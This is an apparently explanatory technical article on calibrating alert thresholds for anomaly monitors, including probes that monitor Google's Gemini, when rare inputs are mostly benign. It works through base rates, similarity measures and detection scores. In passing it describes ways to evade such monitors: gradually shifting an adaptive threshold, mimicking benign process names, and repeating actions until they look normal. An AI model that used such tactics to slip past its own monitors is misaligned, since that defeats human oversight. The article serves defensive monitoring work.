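# Setting alert thresholds for AI monitors when rare inputs are mostly harmless

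## How a monitor decides that an input is unusual

A monitor is a program that checks the inputs to a running system and raises an alert when one looks unusual. Computer security researchers have worked on such programs, called intrusion detection systems, since about 1980, and engineers now also attach monitors to machine-learning models, from image classifiers to chatbots. The main difficulty is that most unusual inputs are harmless, such as a camera's first images of snow or an accountant's midnight login before a tax deadline. Raising an alert for every unusual input would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms, but raising alerts only for the most extreme ones would miss some of the few that matter.

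### From an input to an alert

Suppose a company wants to know when its chatbot receives unusual messages. It first stores a set of past messages, called the reference data. A detector compares each new message with these data and computes a score that rises with how unusual or suspect the message is. The simplest scores are based on probability. *Should I Raise the Red Flag?* (Zohrevand and Glässer, 2019), a review of anomaly scoring, describes a score equal to the negative base-2 logarithm of an input's estimated probability. An input with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores about 10, and one with a one-in-a-million chance scores about 20. Other detectors measure the distance from the new input to the nearest cluster of past ones. Some papers reverse the scale and give strange inputs low scores, so readers have to check the direction before comparing results.

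The company then needs a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags an input. One common way to find it is to run the detector on calibration data, a set of benign inputs, to see how high harmless traffic scores. These inputs may differ from the reference data, and keeping the two separate helps because an input looks too familiar when the detector compares it with a collection that already contains it. If one calibration input in 1,000 scores above the threshold, then roughly one future benign input in 1,000 will too, as long as future traffic resembles the calibration data. Drift, a change over time in the distribution of inputs, breaks that condition even when it is benign, meaning that the system still works as intended. Zohrevand and Glässer warn that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a huge false-alarm rate or routinely let attacks through.

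An alert then goes to a person or to a slower, more expensive model for review. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes both stages for Google's language model. A small classifier called a probe computes a score from the model's internal activations, and the system can intervene when the score passes the threshold. In one experiment, the system relied on the probe for clear cases at either end of the scale and sent the uncertain middle, about 8% of inputs, to a full language model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the error bars were wide.

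In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. They found broad, largely automated support for observing systems and detecting problems, but configuration, investigation and response still depended heavily on people. They also found little proof that the tools work, because only nine of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool evaluated it in live production.

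### Rare, mistaken and harmful inputs

An input can be rare, meaning that few past inputs resemble it. It can also be one that the model gets wrong, or it can be harmful because the person behind it is attacking the system or wants its help in doing damage. A monitor that measures only rarity won't reliably detect errors or harm, though people often treat any one of these properties as a sign of the others.

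Zohrevand and Glässer note that "anomaly" can mean an infrequent event, an event distinct from all the rest, or a departure from what a model of normal behaviour predicts. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the data used to build the model or detector. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier is not necessarily OOD, because it may come from a sparse region of the same distribution.

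Inputs can be unusual without causing mistakes, and the difference can be measured. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, brightening the test pictures step by step. The classifier was right on 94% of the originals, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, and 38% at a factor of 4. Nobody can say at which step the pictures became out-of-distribution, but a monitor that rejected every picture at a factor of 2 would have discarded a correct answer for four out of every five.

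They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every input from outside the training distribution and accepts every input from inside it. Such a detector does best when the unfamiliar inputs are wholly new classes of object, but even in those tests it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. It missed the errors the classifier made on familiar inputs. It caught an even smaller share when the unfamiliar inputs were distorted images or adversarial ones, which an attacker alters to fool the classifier.

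Some designers therefore use separate monitors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, a second checks whether the image is unlike the training data, and a third checks whether the model's internal states or outputs look abnormal.

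All of this concerns whether the model will do its job. But a chatbot that writes working attack code for a criminal may have made no technical mistake, and the request may not have looked unusual. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber-attacks as their test domain partly because harmful prompts there closely resemble the common and valuable requests of people defending their own networks. Attacks are also not always rare. Zohrevand and Glässer give the example of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with requests and can make up more than 30% of its traffic. A detector that assumes attacks are rare may then fail.

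Benign novelty, meaning inputs that are rare or new to the monitor but harmless, causes most of the trouble with thresholds. These inputs get high scores because the monitor is designed to score unusual inputs highly.

### How many alerts are justified

A monitor's detection rate is the share of the inputs it should flag that it actually flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Most papers call this the false-positive rate, but some count ordinary inputs as the positives, so readers must convert those papers' figures before comparing them. Precision, the rate a reviewer experiences, is the share of alerts that are justified. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that the monitor should flag.

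Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Out of *N* inputs, *N·b* deserve a flag and *N·b·d* get one. The other *N·(1 − b)* are benign, and *N·(1 − b)·f* of them raise a false alarm. Dividing the justified alerts by all alerts cancels *N* and gives Bayes' rule:

precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny too.

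In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful and 10,000 are unusual but harmless.

| Kind of input | Inputs per day | Share flagged | Alerts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Benign novelty | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Other benign inputs | 989,900 | 0.1% | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 6,080 |

The monitor flags only 0.6% of benign inputs, but just 1.5% of its alerts are justified, and 82% come from novel but benign inputs. Although the monitor is 150 times more likely to flag a harmful input than a benign one, benign inputs outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so there are about 67 false alarms for every justified alert. At five minutes per alert, review takes about 500 hours of work a day.

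The overall false-alarm rate also does not show which inputs cause most of the false alarms. If engineers removed every false alarm on the 989,900 ordinary inputs, precision would rise only from 1.5% to 1.8%. To make half the alerts justified without losing detections, they would have to cut false alarms from 5,990 a day to 90, or about one in 11,000 benign inputs, and most of that cut would have to come from benign novel inputs.

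Many papers summarise a detector with another number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen target input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to the workload. If every harmful input in the service above outscored all the ordinary traffic, but every harmless novelty outscored every harmful input, the AUROC would be 0.99. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful input would also flag all 10,000 harmless novelties.

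### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of the problem. The base-rate fallacy is people's tendency to ignore how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

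Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. It has two intrusions a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are justified. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are still justified. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are justified, even if the detector misses nothing. Counting every ten records as one event, the installation then has 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector far more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

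Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He also assumed the base rate. He conceded that his scenario fits sudden attacks better than it fits an impostor using a stolen account, who would probably leave traces in many more records.

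Several of the detectors whose published results he checked had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario. These included all the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, though he had only one report on them. Progress since then looks modest. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged the false-alarm rates of machine-learning detectors "only nominally better", with most near one in a hundred and rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

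More recent results can look far better than that, often because of the base rate in the test data. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that a deliberately simple detector, used as a control for more complex designs, reached 97.6% precision at a 0.9% false-alarm rate on one benchmark. This was the only dataset on which the detector's results at a fixed threshold looked attractive. If both figures count the same units, Bayes' rule implies that attacks made up at least 27% of what the detector scored. At Axelsson's base rate, the same false-alarm rate would mean that only about two in a thousand alarms were correct, even if the detector caught every attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and detection rate for rare events, but warns that both can mislead when the test data contain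 too many attacks. It also advises authors to report false positives relative to the amount of benign traffic, so that readers can work out the load on reviewers.

### Why an anomaly is not an attack, and why monitors flag novelty anyway

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why network operators were reluctant to use anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite the great effort researchers had put into them. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports their explanation that intrusion detection differs from the fields where machine learning had done well. Errors do far more harm, since a missed intrusion can be a disaster and each false alarm uses up an analyst's time, while a shop that recommends the wrong book loses little. Network traffic also varies enormously, so there is always more benign novelty. The detector reports that a connection is unusual, but the operator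 needs to know what it means and whether to act, a problem they called the semantic gap. Finally, researchers had few good benchmark datasets with which to show that a detector worked. According to the 2025 survey, most of these problems persist.

These are strong reasons to distrust a novelty alert as evidence of an attack. The argument for raising one anyway is that nobody has examples of harms not yet seen. Guérin and colleagues note that most recent work on monitoring neural networks assumes engineers have no access to unsafe inputs when they build the monitor, so it has to learn from normal data alone. Monitors that look for known harms can miss new ones. Axelsson discusses a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which detectors that search for the signatures of known attacks had sharply lower detection rates on attacks that were new to them. Learned classifiers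 have a related problem. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones.

Novelty detection isn't guaranteed to work either, because attackers adapt to it. Zohrevand and Glässer describe an attacker who feeds a self-adjusting detector a series of slightly odd inputs, each within the accepted range, until the threshold has moved far enough for the real attack to pass. Researchers proposed running anomaly and signature detectors side by side as early as 1988. Axelsson's calculations were discouraging for anomaly detectors, but he left open whether anything else could catch a new kind of intrusion.

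## Server logs: distances that combine similarity and frequency

Each event in a server log is recorded as a set of categories, such as the program that ran, the account that started it, the file it opened and the network protocol it used. A detector cannot subtract one category from another as it can with two temperatures, so someone has to decide how far apart records with different protocols are, and how much the number of past occurrences should matter.

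The simplest detector avoids both decisions and flags every event that has never occurred before. *Exploration of Enterprise Server Data to Assess Ease of Modeling System Behavior* (Altinisik, Sencar and colleagues, 2022) shows why that fails. The study examined ten weeks of logs from 46 servers at a large healthcare organisation. A search for the signatures of known attacks found none, so nearly everything in the logs was presumably benign. Yet in an average week, about 15% of network events, 30% of process events (a process is a running program), 60% of file events and 90% of changes to the registry (the Windows settings database) had not occurred in earlier weeks. These shares fell only slowly as the reference data grew from four weeks to nine.

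These percentages would probably be lower in a complete log, because the organisation had filtered out many routine events before storing the rest. The absolute numbers are more useful. In the tenth week the servers produced more than 250,000 file operations that had not appeared in the previous nine weeks, but only around 200 new process events. A team could review 200 events in a week, but not 250,000. Five machines produced 89% of all the new events, among them a file server and a backup server, which are meant to handle new files.

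Even in this study, the researchers had to decide which events were similar enough to count as the same. They replaced host and user names in file paths with generic identifiers, so that the same program in two people's folders counted as one. They also had to choose which servers to compare. Their rarity score was one minus the share of past server-weeks in which an event had occurred. When they compared each server only with its own past, process events scored 0.37 on average. The average rose to 0.98 when they pooled all 46 servers, because different kinds of server have little in common. Altinisik and colleagues preferred to group servers that run the same service under similar conditions. Comparing a server only with its own past produces the fewest rare events, but an intruder who controls the server can repeat an action until it looks normal.

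### Similarity between categories

Suppose a log has a single attribute, the network protocol, and *N* = 1,000 past records. TCP, which carries most web and email traffic, appears 900 times, UDP 95 times and the seldom-used SCTP 5 times. Write *f(x)* for the number of records with the value *x*, and *n* for the number of different values, which is three here. Chandola, Boriah and Kumar (2007), in *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data*, a technical report from the University of Minnesota, compared fourteen ways to turn such counts into similarities. Five of them show the range of choices:

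| Measure | Both records have value *x* | One has *x*, the other *y* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 1 | 0 |
| Eskin | 1 | *n*² / (*n*² + 2) |
| Inverse occurrence frequency (IOF) | 1 | 1 / (1 + log *f(x)* · log *f(y)*) |
| Occurrence frequency (OF) | 1 | 1 / (1 + log(*N*/*f(x)*) · log(*N*/*f(y)*)) |
| Goodall, third variant | 1 − *f(x)*(*f(x)* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)) | 0 |

For records with several attributes, each of these five measures averages over the attributes. Overlap counts matches. Eskin's measure, which comes from research on network intrusions, penalizes a mismatch less when the attribute has many possible values. IOF and OF adjust mismatches for frequency, in opposite directions. Goodall's measure adjusts matches instead. The fraction in its formula is the probability that two records drawn at random would both have the value *x*, so a match on a rarer value counts for more.

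With natural logarithms, the protocol log gives these similarities:

| Pair | Overlap | Eskin | IOF | OF | Goodall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP and TCP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| SCTP and SCTP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99998 |
| TCP and UDP | 0 | 0.82 | 0.031 | 0.80 | 0 |
| TCP and SCTP | 0 | 0.82 | 0.084 | 0.64 | 0 |
| UDP and SCTP | 0 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0 |

IOF puts TCP nearer to SCTP (similarity 0.084) than to UDP (0.031), because a small count has a small logarithm. OF puts TCP nearer to UDP (0.80) than to SCTP (0.64), because its logarithms grow as a value gets rarer. Changing the base of the logarithms would change the numbers but not either ordering. So two reasonable-looking formulas, applied to the same thousand records, give different answers about which protocol is the odd one out.

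### A rare record that keeps coming back

Now suppose the SCTP records come from a harmless job that runs every few weeks. When it runs again, a nearest-neighbour detector computes the distance from the new record to, say, the fifth or the tenth closest record in the reference data, and uses that distance as the score. If distance is one minus similarity, the scores are:

| Measure | New SCTP record, fifth neighbour | New SCTP record, tenth neighbour | New TCP record, either |
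| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eskin | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| IOF | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| OF | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Goodall | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.81 |

With the fifth neighbour, the first four measures agree. The reference data contain five exact copies of the SCTP record, so each measure scores it zero without using its formula for mismatches. With the tenth neighbour, there are too few copies, so the detector also compares the record with those of other protocols. The number of neighbours therefore acts as a second, easily overlooked threshold. A benign record with at least that many past copies scores zero, while one with fewer may raise an alert each time it recurs.

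Engineers set the threshold on the same scale as the scores, so once the copies run out, the choice of measure matters through how it ranks records. For example, a record with ten attributes could match ordinary TCP traffic on everything except the protocol. OF gives it a distance from that traffic of 0.036 if the protocol is SCTP and 0.020 if it is UDP, so the rarer protocol, SCTP, scores higher. Under IOF the distances are 0.092 and 0.097, so SCTP scores slightly lower. Overlap and Eskin give both records the same distance. An engineer who wants fewer alerts about rare benign jobs might therefore prefer IOF.

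Using IOF would be a mistake for most monitors. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a value that occurred exactly once has an IOF similarity of 1 to every other value. If the detector counts the new record itself, a protocol that has never appeared before gets *f* = 1 and looks identical to TCP. OF at least rates the new protocol as less similar to TCP (0.58) than SCTP is (0.64). Neither formula works for a count of zero, so whoever builds the detector has to choose a convention for new values, which are the ones a novelty monitor is meant to catch.

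Goodall's measure treats the recurring job differently, because a match on SCTP is worth almost 1 and a match on TCP only 0.19. If a record's score is its distance to its fifth neighbour, the rare record scores almost 0 and the most common record in the log scores 0.81. That is good for the benign job and bad for everything else, at least with one attribute. With many attributes the effect is milder, and two records that share several rare values look close, which may be what the engineer wants. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2023), in *A general framework for implementing distances for categorical variables*, point out that Goodall's measure is not a proper distance, because a value can have a non-zero distance to itself. The fourth variant in the Minnesota report reverses the weights, so a match on TCP is worth 0.81 and a match on SCTP almost nothing. A detector using that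 variant would give the SCTP job a high score however many copies of the job it had for comparison, as long as the job stayed rare.

None of the five measures accounts for which values occur together. Chandola and colleagues give the example of 90 coloured shapes in which red occurs 35 times and circles 28 times, but red circles only twice. The equivalent in a log might be a common administrator account starting a common program for the first time. The nearest-neighbour step recovers some of this information, since such a record has few exact copies. The alternative is to treat every combination of values as its own category, but van de Velden and colleagues note that the number of combinations soon becomes very large.

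### How well the measures found outliers

The Minnesota researchers tested all fourteen measures on 23 data sets, most from a public machine-learning repository and two made from generated network data. In each, they treated one class of records as outliers. The reference data contained only normal records, and the test set was half normal records and half outliers. The detector ranked the test records by their distance to the tenth nearest neighbour, and the researchers measured the fraction of the top half that were outliers. Guessing would give 0.5. They repeated the test with the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are.

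| Measure | Nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Eskin | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| IOF | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| OF | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Goodall, third variant | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Lin | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Lin's measure, which the researchers derived from information theory, uses frequency for both matches and mismatches. It did well with both detectors. OF beat IOF in both columns, consistent with the argument about one-off values. Eskin did worse than guessing in the nearest-neighbour test, and the researchers observed that it performed very poorly when attributes had many possible values, as they usually do in logs.

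Individual results varied widely around these averages. On two of the data sets labelled as KDD network data, OF with the nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.90 and 0.83, while Goodall's third variant scored 0.01 and 0.00. OF's results on the same two data sets fell to zero when it was used with the local outlier factor instead. A result near zero is much worse than random guessing, because it means that almost every outlier received a lower score than almost every normal record, which no choice of threshold can correct.

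Chandola and colleagues concluded that no measure was best everywhere. Calikus, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2019), in *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, reached a similar conclusion about data streams after building and comparing twenty detectors. The Minnesota results are also a poor guide to the workload of a deployed monitor. Half of the test records were outliers, a far higher share than in any server log, and the "outliers" were one class among several, with no separate group of harmless novelties that a detector might wrongly flag. The results are good evidence that the choice of measure matters, but they offer little help in choosing one for a particular log.

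### Counting near-copies

The measures so far assign a similarity to each pair of values and then look at a handful of neighbours. Another approach is to keep the idea of a count but let similar items contribute to it. For an item *x*, such as a command line, the pooled count is

c(x) = Σ f(y) · k(x, y)

where the sum runs over all the different past items *y*, *f(y)* is the number of times *y* occurred, and *k(x, y)* is the similarity between the two, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *k* is 1 for identical items and 0 for all others, *c(x)* is simply the ordinary count.

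A command that contains today's date has never occurred before in exactly that form. If the reference data hold 400 near-copies, each with a similarity of 0.9 to the new command, its pooled count is 400 × 0.9 = 360. Another string that occurred twice and resembles nothing else has a pooled count of 2. Exact counts would make the dated command look rarer, with 0 occurrences against 2 for the other string. Dividing the pooled count by the number of records and taking the negative base-2 logarithm, as with the probability scores described earlier, gives a score that rises with strangeness. In a log of a million records, the dated command scores about 11 and the other string about 19, so a threshold of 15 separates them.

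Ecologists also arrived at this formula. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) describes a community by each species' share of the population and a table of similarities between species. Multiplying the table by the shares gives each species' average similarity to the members of the community, which is *c(x)* divided by the total count. One example in the paper sets the similarity at 0.8 for species of the same genus, 0.5 for species from different genera of the same family, and 0 for more distantly related species. An engineer could similarly grade file paths by the folders they share.

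One of their measures of diversity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of these values, so the average score of a server's own traffic is the base-2 logarithm of its diversity. If one server's log is as diverse as 1,024 equally common and wholly unrelated events, its records score 10 on average, while the records of a server with a diversity of 16 average 4. A single threshold for both servers would produce either a great many alerts from the first or hardly any from the second.

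*Detecting Relative Anomaly* (Neuberg and Shi, 2016) measures the similarity of two records as exp(−*d*²/γ), where *d* is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly similarity fades. It shows that the pooled count, the sum of a record's similarities to all the others, is then proportional to a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how common a region of the data is. That estimate places a small bump over every past observation and adds up the heights of the bumps at the point in question. If the sum includes only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, it is approximately a linear function of the average distance to them. Counting near-copies and measuring distances to neighbours are therefore much the same method. Image detectors apply this method to features that a neural network has learned.

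### The choice of similarity decides the result

The width of *k* matters a great deal, as the width of the bumps does in a kernel density estimate. If γ is infinite, every record is equally similar to every other and all the scores are the same. As γ shrinks towards zero, each record resembles only its own copies, and the pooled count turns back into the exact count. In the example of the dated command, dividing γ by 50 makes the bumps about seven times narrower and raises the similarity of 0.9 to the fiftieth power, which gives 0.005. The 400 near-copies then contribute only 2.1, about level with the strange string's 2. Dividing γ by 100 instead leaves the dated command with 0.01, so it looks far stranger than the string that resembles nothing.

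Large logs create the opposite problem. Suppose *k* gives even unrelated strings a similarity of 0.001. In a log of a million records, this adds about 1,000 to every pooled count. The dated command's count becomes 1,360 and the strange string's becomes 1,002, so the 180-fold difference between them nearly disappears. Setting small similarities to zero, or using only the nearest neighbours, prevents this.

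The choice of similarity measure also determines what an attacker can imitate. If the measure compares spelling, a malicious program named scvhost.exe is nearly identical to svchost.exe, an ordinary Windows process, and would inherit most of its count. Comparing the software's digital signatures would show no similarity between the two, but it can't show whether two commands differ only in the date. An attacker can change anything the designer treats as unimportant without raising the score.

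*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) warns that different choices of similarity can produce opposing results. It suggests thinking about the similarity of two species in terms of how diverse a community would be if it contained only those two, in equal proportions. If their similarity is *s*, the community has 2/(1 + *s*) effective species, which is 2 when *s* is 0, about 1.05 when *s* is 0.9, and 1 when *s* is 1. An engineer who is unsure about *k* can take a few pairs of log entries and ask how many kinds of event each pair represents for the purpose of catching intruders. This won't settle every case, but it is easier to debate than a value of γ. The engineer also has to choose how far back the reference data go and how fast old records lose weight, since both affect the counts *f(y)*.

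### A compression score for server processes

Powell (2021), in *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning*, treated a rare event as more familiar when its parts were familiar, which captures similarity without a formula for comparing pairs. Powell aimed to detect lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine in a network moves on to others. The study monitored 125 high-value machines on a working corporate network with thousands of hosts, and compared one day of new activity with the preceding days.

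When two machines communicate, a sequence of processes runs. During a login to a central server, for example, one process may open the connection and another may then load drivers. Powell first grouped machines into roles, such as file server or workstation, and compared each connection with past connections to machines in the same role. An older technique split the sequences into runs of six consecutive processes and counted how often each run had occurred before. It worked badly because roughly 15% of the about 140,000 runs in a day were more than ten standard deviations from the mean, so even that extreme threshold would have produced 21,000 alerts.

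Six consecutive processes may be unrelated, since hours can pass between them. Powell therefore grouped processes that ran within seconds of each other into clusters and counted those instead. There were about a tenth as many clusters as six-process runs, and only 10% of the clusters lay beyond four standard deviations. But many clusters still occurred only once, including 60% of the distinct clusters among connections to one group of central login servers.

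Many of these one-off clusters arose because ordinary events happened to fall close together. On file servers, the only cluster that occurred once was the process ntoskrnl twice in a row. A single ntoskrnl was the most common cluster there, making up around half of all occurrences, but in an exact count the pair appeared as something new.

Powell's solution was Krimp, an algorithm that compresses a collection of sequences by giving short codes to the pieces that occur often. It starts with a code for each single process, then tries longer pieces one at a time, keeping each only if it makes the whole collection shorter. The code length of a piece is the negative logarithm of its share of all the pieces in use. A cluster's score is the total length of the codes needed to write it. With base-2 logarithms, a process that makes up half of all use takes 1 bit, so two in a row take 2 bits, even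 if the pair has never occurred. A process that makes up a thousandth of all use takes about 10 bits.

On web servers, 19 clusters occurred only once, and a detector that flags novel clusters would have flagged all of them. Powell set a matching threshold for the compression score, and only 7 of the 19 exceeded it. One cluster of nine copies of the most common process had a shorter code than a two-process cluster that had occurred more often. Over all 125 machines, a threshold of four standard deviations flagged 5% of clusters with the compression score and 10% with plain frequency. The compression score flags fewer clusters than plain frequency only at thresholds above about three standard deviations, and it flags more at lower ones.

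Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the detector still finds intruders. Powell had no real attacks to test with, so he added to each role one cluster from another role, chosen at random, and checked whether the score ranked it above the role's own clusters. The compression score reached an AUROC of about 0.8. That is too low for a monitor to rely on this score alone, but some of the added clusters may have been normal in their new role, in which case the figure understates the score's accuracy.

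In this test, a score that combined frequency with shared parts did best, and plain frequency came second. Two of the methods that did worse scored clusters by their similarity to others and ignored how often each had occurred. Powell blamed that omission for the poor result of one of them.

Testing with planted clusters could not reveal one weakness of the compression score. If an intruder runs only common processes, but in an order no administrator would use, Krimp can still encode the resulting cluster with short codes. The more of the sequence Krimp encodes as familiar single processes, the lower the score, regardless of what the processes do together. The 12 web-server clusters that dropped below the threshold were probably benign, like nearly everything else in the log, but the compression score could not be used to confirm this.

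### When the anomalies are frequent

The discussion so far assumes that frequent events are normal. Denial-of-service floods, mentioned earlier, are one exception. Another is scraping, in which automated programs collect a website's contents. Scrapers can make thousands of similar visits, and each visit raises the pooled count of the others, so a detector based on frequency eventually gives them low scores.

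Neuberg and Shi proposed relative anomaly detection for such cases. It asks how far a record lies from the most typical records, and not merely whether it has neighbours. Their main method borrows from research on social networks, where a person's popularity depends on how many people like them and on how popular those people are. A record's popularity is likewise proportional to the sum of its similarities to all records, each multiplied by that record's own popularity:

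λ · s(x) = Σ k(x, y) · s(y)

Here *s* is popularity, λ is a constant, and the sum runs over every record in the reference data, including copies. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by repetition. It starts by giving every record the same popularity, computes the sums, rescales them, and repeats with the results until the values settle. The sums in the first round equal the pooled count *c(x)*. Later rounds reduce the influence of records that are far from most others.

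A small hypothetical log shows the difference. It contains 900 identical ordinary visits, 100 identical scraper visits and one odd but harmless visit. The similarity between an ordinary visit and a scraper visit is 0.01. The odd visit has a similarity of 0.1 to the ordinary visits and 0 to the scraper visits.

| Record | Pooled count | Popularity (ordinary = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary visit | 901 | 1 |
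| Scraper visit | 109 | 0.011 |
| Odd but harmless visit | 91 | 0.10 |

The harmless visit is the strangest record in the log when records are scored by pooled count, so any threshold that catches the scrapers also flags it. Scoring by popularity instead makes the scrapers about nine times less typical than the harmless visit. Their hundred neighbours no longer make them look typical, because those neighbours also have low popularity.

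Neuberg and Shi describe a second method, which first labels the records with the highest pooled counts as normal. Every other record is scored by the length of its shortest path to a normal one. The path can pass through other records, and its length is the sum of the squared distances of its steps, so five steps of distance 1 add up to 5, while a single step of distance 5 counts as 25. A record connected to a normal one through gradual intermediate cases therefore scores much lower than one across a gap. This seems sensible for benign novelty, since many harmless changes are small departures from something familiar.

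They tried both methods on two data sets from Google, each with 1,000 records and two features. In the first, experts had identified a loose group of visits as typical of scrapers. When the researchers flagged the top 20% of records, the frequency-based score missed some of the scrapers and flagged harmless visits at the edge of the normal group. The popularity score and the shortest-path method gave the same classification, with no errors. The second data set recorded how busy a Wi-Fi channel was. The channel was idle in 72% of the records, and experts regarded heavy use as the anomaly. The frequency-based score flagged two small groups of medium use and treated most of the heavy use as normal, because it was common. The popularity score flagged the heavy use.

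This is more a demonstration than a test, because the data sets were small, the researchers could inspect them on a two-dimensional plot, and they chose the share of records to flag. Flagging 20% without error is possible only if scrapers make up exactly 20% of the data, and someone running a live monitor does not know that share in advance. Neuberg and Shi suggest plotting the scores in order and placing the threshold at a visible jump. The scraping data had such a jump, but a log with many kinds of harmless novelty may not.

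The method also assumes that the biggest, densest groups are normal and that distance from them is suspicious. In the healthcare organisation's logs, the file server, the backup server and the machines that ran security software always behaved unlike the others. If engineers pooled all 46 servers, a relative score would probably flag those machines every week, and more data would not help, because recurrence does not lower that score. With a pooled count, by contrast, an attacker can lower the score by persisting. Which error is worse depends on what the frequent oddities in a particular log are, so someone has to inspect a sample of them.

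## Image classifiers: scores for unfamiliar inputs

A log record comes with ready-made categories, but an image is a grid of pixel values, and two photographs of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel. Image detectors therefore compare values that a trained classifier computes from the images. The classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, called features. It then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit.

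The four scores in this section use either the logits or the features, so engineers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. Most papers assign high values to familiar images, so the formulas below reverse the sign where necessary to make unfamiliar images score high.

### Softmax and energy

The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, *z*₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

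p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax score is 1 − max p_k, or one minus the probability of the predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a simple baseline, and Li and colleagues still found it highly competitive in 2025. The energy score, from 2020, uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

energy = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy score is close to minus that logit. Suppose a classifier knows only cats, dogs and trucks, and produces these logits for three harmless photographs:

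| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax score | Energy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat in good light | 10, 2, 1 | 0.0005 | −10.0 |
| A cat beside a dog | 10, 10, 1 | 0.50 | −10.7 |
| A cat in fog | 4, −4, −5 | 0.0005 | −4.0 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The foggy cat's logits are each 6 lower than the well-lit cat's, so both images get the same softmax score, but the foggy cat's energy score is 6 higher. The picture of two animals gets the highest softmax score and the lowest energy score. Softmax therefore tends to flag harmless images that fit more than one class, and energy tends to flag those with weak evidence for every class, such as images of faint or distant objects. Real fog would probably also shrink the differences between the logits and raise both scores.

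Neither score can catch an unfamiliar image that the classifier confidently puts in the wrong class. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cars and trucks. If a dog has the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier may label it a truck with high confidence.

### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis score, which researchers began using for this purpose in 2018, measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of the closest class. Write *a* for the image's features, μ_c for the average of the training images in class *c*, and *V* for the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The score is

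min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

Along a single direction, the formula divides the squared displacement by the variance of the past data. A displacement of 10 gives a score of 10²/100 = 1 along a direction with variance 100, and 10²/1 = 100 along a direction with variance 1. The Mahalanobis distance is the square root of this score, so it is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. Papers often leave out the square root, in which case a threshold of 5 on the distance becomes 25 on the score.

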